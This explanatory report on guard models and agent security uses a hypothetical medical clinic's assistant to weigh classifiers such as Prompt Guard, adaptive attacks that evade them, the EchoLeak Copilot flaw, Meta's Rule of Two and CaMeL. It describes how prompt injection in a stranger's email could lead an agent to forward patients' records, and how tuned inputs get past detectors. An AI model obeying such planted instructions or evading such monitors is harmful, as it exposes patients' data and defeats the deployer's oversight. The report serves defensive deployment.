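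Failed attempts also set off alarms, so Meta recommends Prompt Guard partly as a monitoring tool. David C expects attackers will usually need to refine an attack, so a deployer who watches for failed attempts may notice it early.

Defenders can also adapt. Chang and colleagues built a guard that checks requests and replies separately. If a jailbreak gets past the request check but the reply check catches the harmful reply, the system saves the request and compares later ones with it. The guard started with no saved examples, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks on average.

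This would help the clinic against an attack that many people copy. The test is weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to the guard, because its attacks were either fixed or tuned against the chat model. The system also learns only from the misses that its second check catches, so it can't learn from an attack that gets past both the guard and that check.

### Is a guard worth having if someone can beat it?

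In computer security, a boundary is a control that has to hold even against people who work hard to get through it. A clinic's record server, for example, checks a password before it releases a file, and persuasion doesn't change the result. Some security specialists argue that a guard model should never be used as a boundary.

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025) that he is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep looking for the other 5%. He is most worried about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. After reading the study by Nasr and colleagues, he wrote in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that he did not expect reliable defences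 any time soon.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, supports his concern. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as critical and says it let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

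Nasr and colleagues and Meta take the other view, that a guard can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Such a guard can still stop casual attackers and slow down the rest.

How much a guard helps depends on who attacks and how much harm each successful attack does. Suppose the clinic faces 100 casual attacks and one determined attack a year, all of which would succeed without a guard. The guard stops 70 of the casual attacks but not the determined one, so successful attacks fall from 101 to 31. If each success does the same harm, such as getting the assistant to write something foolish, the guard prevents 69% of the harm.

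Now suppose that each casual success costs the clinic $100, while the determined attacker costs it $1 million by stealing every patient's records. The guard stops the same attacks as before, but it prevents only $7,000 of the $1.01 million in harm, or less than 1%, because nearly all of the harm comes from the attack it can't stop.

The second view therefore suits a public chat assistant that has no access to private records or tools. A successful jailbreak may produce bad advice, but it doesn't expose other people's data. Willison's view suits an agent that reads strangers' email and can send out patients' records. David C says that if the risk that remains after such precautions is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

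Meta accepts both arguments, since it publishes Prompt Guard and also advises deployers not to depend on detection alone. Its *Agents Rule of Two* tells developers to limit what agents can do unsupervised until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

The case for using a guard that can be beaten also depends on most attackers not adapting. That is plausible today, but it may become less true as language models automate more of the attack. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks were less effective than human attackers. If cheap software becomes as effective as people, a casual attacker could run an adaptive attack without much skill or patience.

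### Does publishing a guard make it weaker?

Anyone can download Prompt Guard and test attacks on their own computer, where they can see its exact score for each attempt and try as often as they like without alerting the deployment's operator. This removes much of the risk that an adaptive attacker would otherwise run. In the model card for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta says the detector is "not immune to adaptive attacks" and warns that attackers may take advantage of its open release.

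The attacker still has to know or guess which guard the clinic uses, but only a few are popular. An attacker who can also download the assistant's model can practise against both.

Keeping the design secret seems to help somewhat. One of the twelve defences, MELON, detects injections by running the agent a second time and comparing its actions. Against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON's design and still succeeded 76% of the time without it. This test measured the effect of knowing a method, so publishing a classifier's weights could have a larger or smaller effect.

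Guards can fail even when their owners keep them closed. Google doesn't publish Model Armor's weights, but the automated attack, which had access to the guard's scores, still succeeded against it more than 90% of the time. Microsoft's classifier in Copilot, which also failed, was closed too. These cases show that secrecy is not enough to protect a guard, but not how much worse the same guards would have done if their owners had published them.

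Publishing a guard also lets outsiders find its faults. In 2024, researchers reported that they could get the first Prompt Guard to label malicious prompts as benign in almost all cases, according to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. They told Meta, which acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix. Meta says version 2 is more resistant to manipulation, and it still invites reports of weaknesses.

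A fix helps only the deployers who install it. Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers without its customers doing anything, but the clinic has to replace its own copy of an open guard. Until it does, attackers can read about a fault that the clinic's copy still has.

Open weights also let the clinic change the guard. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends training the detector further on a deployer's own data. This should make it more accurate on the clinic's mail, and an attacker practising on the public version would have a slightly different model from the clinic's. The private copy may still share most of the original's weaknesses, so the clinic should count more on the gain in accuracy than on keeping its version secret.

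For most honest deployers, an open guard is probably still the better choice, because they can test it on their own data and run it without sending users' messages to another company. A large company with a security team could reasonably keep an additional guard private. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is usual in security research, that the attacker knows the system's design, and the clinic should assume the same when it decides what its assistant may do.

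### Using two different detectors

The clinic could make evasion harder by running two detectors if an attack that fools one rarely fools the other. In September 2026, Wen and colleagues tested whether such attacks carry over, using their probe, which reads Qwen3-4B's hidden states, and ProtectAI's detector, which reads only the text. They set both detectors to flag 5% of harmless inputs and tuned an input against the probe with full access to the probe's internals.

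| Detector | Recall on ordinary attacks | Recall on attacks tuned against the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' probe | 100% | 47.5% |
| ProtectAI | 62.5% | 60% |

The tuned input cut the probe's recall by more than half but barely affected ProtectAI's detector. If the two detectors' misses were independent, running both would catch 1 − (0.525 × 0.4), or 79%, of the tuned attacks. If ProtectAI's detector missed only attacks that the probe also missed, the pair would catch 60%. Running both would also flag more harmless inputs than either detector alone, up to 10% of them.

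This single result doesn't show that stacked guards withstand an adaptive attacker. Wen and colleagues used one small model and two very different detectors, whereas two text classifiers trained on similar data would probably share more weaknesses. More importantly, the attack targeted only the probe. An attacker who knew about both detectors would look for an input that got past both, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks still succeeded against several guards combined.

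## What a deployer must do beyond installing a guard

A guard is a separate download from the model it protects, so an honest deployer has to install it to get any benefit. The deployer then still has to deal with the attacks it misses.

It is hard to tell how many deployers install a guard. Meta's first Prompt Guard had 4,494,080 downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as of 9 September 2026. That figure covers the previous 30 days, according to the forum thread *Model download statistics*, but it doesn't show how many deployers use the model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every request for certain files, and its *Hub documentation* says the figures include repeat downloads by the same user. About 1,500 automated systems that each requested one of these files 100 times a day would produce the same total.

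The count is also for the 2024 version, which Meta has since replaced. In Li and Liu's tests, that version flagged 99% of harmless sentences containing attack-like words, so the clinic should check which version it is downloading.

### Does hosting software come with a guard?

Some companies that host models turn filters on for their customers. Microsoft applies default filters to all the models in its Foundry service except audio models. For text models, the defaults cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in requests and replies, and jailbreaks in requests. The list of defaults doesn't include a check for instructions planted in documents. Spotlighting, which encodes documents so that the model can more easily tell them apart from instructions, is also off by default. Even a customer of a managed service may therefore have to turn on protection against indirect injection.

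People who run the software themselves usually have to add the guard too. *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*, part of the documentation for the open-source AI platform Open Data Hub, has the deployer create a separate guardrails component. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, leaves its users even more exposed if they configure it badly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that a 293-day scan of the internet found 175,108 Ollama servers that outsiders could reach, almost half of which offered tool calling. SentinelLABS says these servers operate outside the guardrails and monitoring that hosted platforms provide by default. It did not test whether owners had added a guard, and it saw over a third of the servers only once, so the scan doesn't show how many working services lack one.

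Attackers can also bypass a guard if the model server accepts connections from the internet. Even if the clinic's web page sends each message to the guard, an outsider can skip the page and write to the model directly. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine. According to its documentation, vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, has an access key that protects only some of the addresses on the server. The clinic should let only its own application connect to the model server.

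### Tools that make installation easier

Guards need different prompts and return different labels, so trying several is tedious. Mozilla.ai built any-guardrail to fix this. Its product page, *One interface for keeping AI agents safe*, describes a common interface for switching between guards. For Prompt Guard 2, any-guardrail returns a yes-or-no verdict and a score that rises with risk. The clinic still has to accept Meta's licence and log in to Hugging Face before first use, according to the documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*. It also has to choose a new threshold whenever it switches guards, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for both.

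ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, worked with OpenAI for months before the release of gpt-oss-safeguard to find out what developers needed, test the model and write documentation. ROOST started a Model Community, where developers can share what they learn. In March 2026, ROOST and OpenAI released six ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The policies cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and OpenAI presents them as a starting point for developers to adapt. A clinic with teenage patients could use the body-ideals policy almost immediately, but it would have to write its own rule about doses.

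Guard models return a verdict, and the deployer's own code has to act on it. A clinic that installs a guard but never connects its verdict to the chat page pays to run the guard and gets no protection from it.

### Fitting the guard to the clinic's messages

The any-guardrail documentation gives three test results for Prompt Guard 2. It caught 97% of the attacks in one dataset, wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless sentences in NotInject, and had an F1 of only 0.24 on a third dataset. The clinic can't predict from these results how the detector will handle letters from hospitals and patients. Artificial Analysis notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guards, so the clinic has to run its own test.

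The clinic can start by collecting a few weeks of ordinary messages and having staff label a sample. This sample will mostly measure false alarms, since it may contain no attacks. To measure recall, the clinic needs attacks from public collections. It should place both the attacks and some harmless instructions in copies of the same letters, so that the detector can't use the clinic's letterhead to tell them apart.

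If the clinic uses Prompt Guard 2, it would next train the model further on part of the labelled data. If it uses gpt-oss-safeguard, it would read the guard's mistakes and reword the policy. Further training can also adapt a guard to another language. MinhNghia reports in *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-vi* that a version retrained for Vietnamese caught 98.8% of malicious test texts, with a precision of 99.8%. A clinic with Vietnamese patients could try it, but would still need to test it on their messages.

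The final test should use texts from a source that played no part in training, as Fomin did by leaving out whole datasets. The clinic could set aside all the mail from one hospital and all the attacks from one public collection, and it also has to avoid using these texts when it rewords the policy. If staff revise a policy until it gets every test message right, the score no longer predicts how the policy will do on new ones. *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, a small community adaptation of Prompt Guard 2, has this problem, as its developer admits. A set of 53 prompts guided three rounds of development, so the model's perfect score on them overstates its accuracy. Even a perfect score on 53 fresh prompts would not rule out a true error rate of 5.5%, because a model with that rate would still get all 53 right about 5% of the time (0.945<sup>53</sup> ≈ 0.05).

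After that, the clinic can use its own harmless mail to set the threshold, weighing false alarms against missed attacks. It should repeat the test when it replaces the assistant's model, begins serving patients in another language or gives the assistant a new tool. Some changes are easy to miss, such as an update that lets a read-only connection to another program start writing to it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns of such updates and recommends blocking the new ability until someone has reviewed it.

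### Logs, repeat offenders and privacy

A clinic that runs its own model also has to watch for abuse itself. OpenAI's guide lists the minimum to record about an agent: who started the task, which agent ran it, what it tried to do and to which destination, which approvals and checks applied, and what changed as a result. With such a log, the clinic can tell a blocked attempt to send records from one that succeeded. The agent should not have access to the log or the guard's files.

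The clinic can also use the log to act against people who keep attacking the assistant. Ten flagged jailbreak attempts from one patient's account in an hour are a good reason to suspend that account's access. A fixed limit over a long period would be unfair, though. With a false positive rate of 1%, a patient who sends 300 harmless messages a year will set off about three false alarms, so suspending accounts after three flags a year would mainly punish the people who use the service most. A member of staff should read the messages before suspending anyone, and a suspended patient must still be able to phone the clinic.

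Some free software exists for this work. ROOST (2025) is developing Osprey for investigating incidents and Coop for human review of flagged content. Both are probably more than a single clinic needs, but a company that runs assistants for hundreds of clinics could use them.

Every stored conversation adds to the harm a data breach could do, and patients tell a medical assistant things they would tell few people. OpenAI's guide warns that keeping prompts and other content can create privacy obligations, and suggests keeping the details of each decision while minimising or redacting the content. For most messages, the clinic could keep the time, the account, and the guard's score and verdict, and delete the text within days.

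If the clinic deletes all the unflagged text, it can't discover what its guard missed. A reasonable compromise is to keep flagged messages and a small random sample of the rest for a month or so, and to restrict who can read them. The clinic should tell patients about this and check what local law on medical data allows.

### Giving the agent only what the task needs

A guard estimates whether an action is acceptable. OpenAI's guide calls such checks advisory and says they should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. It recommends placing firm limits as close as possible to the system they protect. At the clinic, the record server can refuse to release any file but the logged-in patient's, even if that patient has jailbroken the assistant.

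Permissions can also vary by task. When the receptionist asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the software can give the assistant temporary access to those messages and nothing else. If one of them contains a request to forward three patients' records, the assistant cannot open the records or send mail. Its access should expire when the task ends. In an emergency, staff have to both stop the assistant and cancel its access, since OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a credential working elsewhere.

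Limiting one of an agent's actions may leave others open. OpenAI describes an agent, similar to the clinic's assistant, that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send one without approval. But it has already read the sensitive case and might disclose it through another permitted route, such as a web request. The clinic has to limit both what the assistant can read and where it can send data.

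#### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a quick way to find dangerous combinations of permissions. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy text, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's warning about combining private data, untrustworthy text and a way to send information out, but it also covers harmful changes, such as cancelling appointments.

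| What the clinic removes | What the assistant can still do | What the clinic gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy text | Update records and send messages at the staff's request | Automatic handling of mail from patients and strangers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Search public websites and fill in forms | Answers that use a patient's record |
| Changes and outside communication | Read mail and records and draft replies | Sending without a person's approval |

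For the clinic, the last row is the most practical choice. The first row is less secure than it looks if "trustworthy" only means mail from a known address, because someone may have broken into the sender's account. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session. For example, the assistant could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens a patient's record.

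Meta says that following the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in a reply. An assistant that can only read and draft could still follow a planted instruction to leave an urgent test result out of its summary. Meta doesn't report how many tasks agents fail to complete under the rule. It expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, particularly agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

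### Separating strangers' text from decisions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent use information from an untrusted email without letting the email determine the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to find the time of a patient's scan in a hospital's email and put it in the diary. The privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools, but never the email. It writes a short program that opens the email, has the quarantined model extract the time, and adds the time to the diary. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. If the email also contains an instruction to forward records, the records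 aren't forwarded, because the program has no step for that and the quarantined model can't add one.

An attacker could still supply a false value, such as the wrong time. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against the deployer's rules before each tool call. The clinic's rule for sending a document *d* to a recipient *r* might be

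allow send(d, r) only if source(r) = clinic's own records and r ∈ readers(d).

An address taken from a stranger's email fails the first condition, no matter how convincing the email is. Following the rule doesn't ensure that the time of a scan is correct, so the receptionist should still check important details.

CaMeL checks its rules only when the program reaches a tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it runs, which can enforce rules about the order of steps and about which steps must happen before the program finishes. The clinic could require approval before the assistant sends out any record, or require that the assistant pass every urgent message to a nurse before it finishes. If a program could break a rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The checker sometimes rejects safe programs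 because it simplifies loops.

#### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a much larger drop in completed tasks when one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which implies about 27 points for the other three.

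They measured security on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attack cases per model.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

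The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. The first agent included untrusted text in its message to the second, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, but it lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

No attack in this test succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might. A clinic that runs a modest open-weight model on its own server would probably get more protection from CaMeL, but would probably also see more tasks fail. The clinic would first have to describe exactly what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program before any tool has run. Like PlanGuard's fixed list of actions, CaMeL works poorly for open-ended requests,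 so the clinic could use it for routine jobs, such as copying appointment times, and have staff supervise the rest.

### Asking a person before an important action

Some actions have legitimate uses but would do too much damage if the assistant got them wrong, and rules in ordinary software can decide when to ask a person about them. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that intercepts an agent's actions on a computer and follows written rules to allow them, deny them or ask the user. The program handled 13 of 14 test actions as intended and wrongly denied one deletion that it should have asked about. Fourteen actions chosen by the developer are too few to estimate reliability, but the average time of 0.2 milliseconds does show that such rules add almost no delay.

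Meta, too, warns that people may approve actions without reading them. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, what it will change and where any data will go. At the clinic, the screen should show "Send Maria Lopez's blood test to this outside address", along with the address and the attachment, taken from the tool call rather than the assistant's description.

### Three failures at the clinic

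The table assumes that the clinic has installed a content guard, an injection detector and a check on tool calls.

| Failure | What the guards do | What limits the damage if they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells a patient to take a dangerous dose | The content guard checks the request and the reply against the clinic's rule about doses | The chat page answers questions about doses with the approved leaflet, and a nurse reviews a sample of conversations and phones patients at risk |
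| A stranger's email leads the assistant to send out patients' records | The detector may flag the email, and the check on tool calls may block the sending | The assistant has no access to records while it sorts mail, and the mail server sends records only to addresses on file |
| The assistant sends patients a false cancellation in the clinic's name | The check on tool calls compares the message with what the receptionist asked for | A person approves messages to patients, the mail server limits how many go out per hour, and the log shows whom to contact with a correction |

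Limiting permissions helps least with the dangerous dose, because the reply alone can lead the patient to harm. The clinic should therefore spend most of its guard-testing time on replies about medicines and self-harm. For the other two failures, setting up the record server and the mail server carefully can do more good than testing guards.
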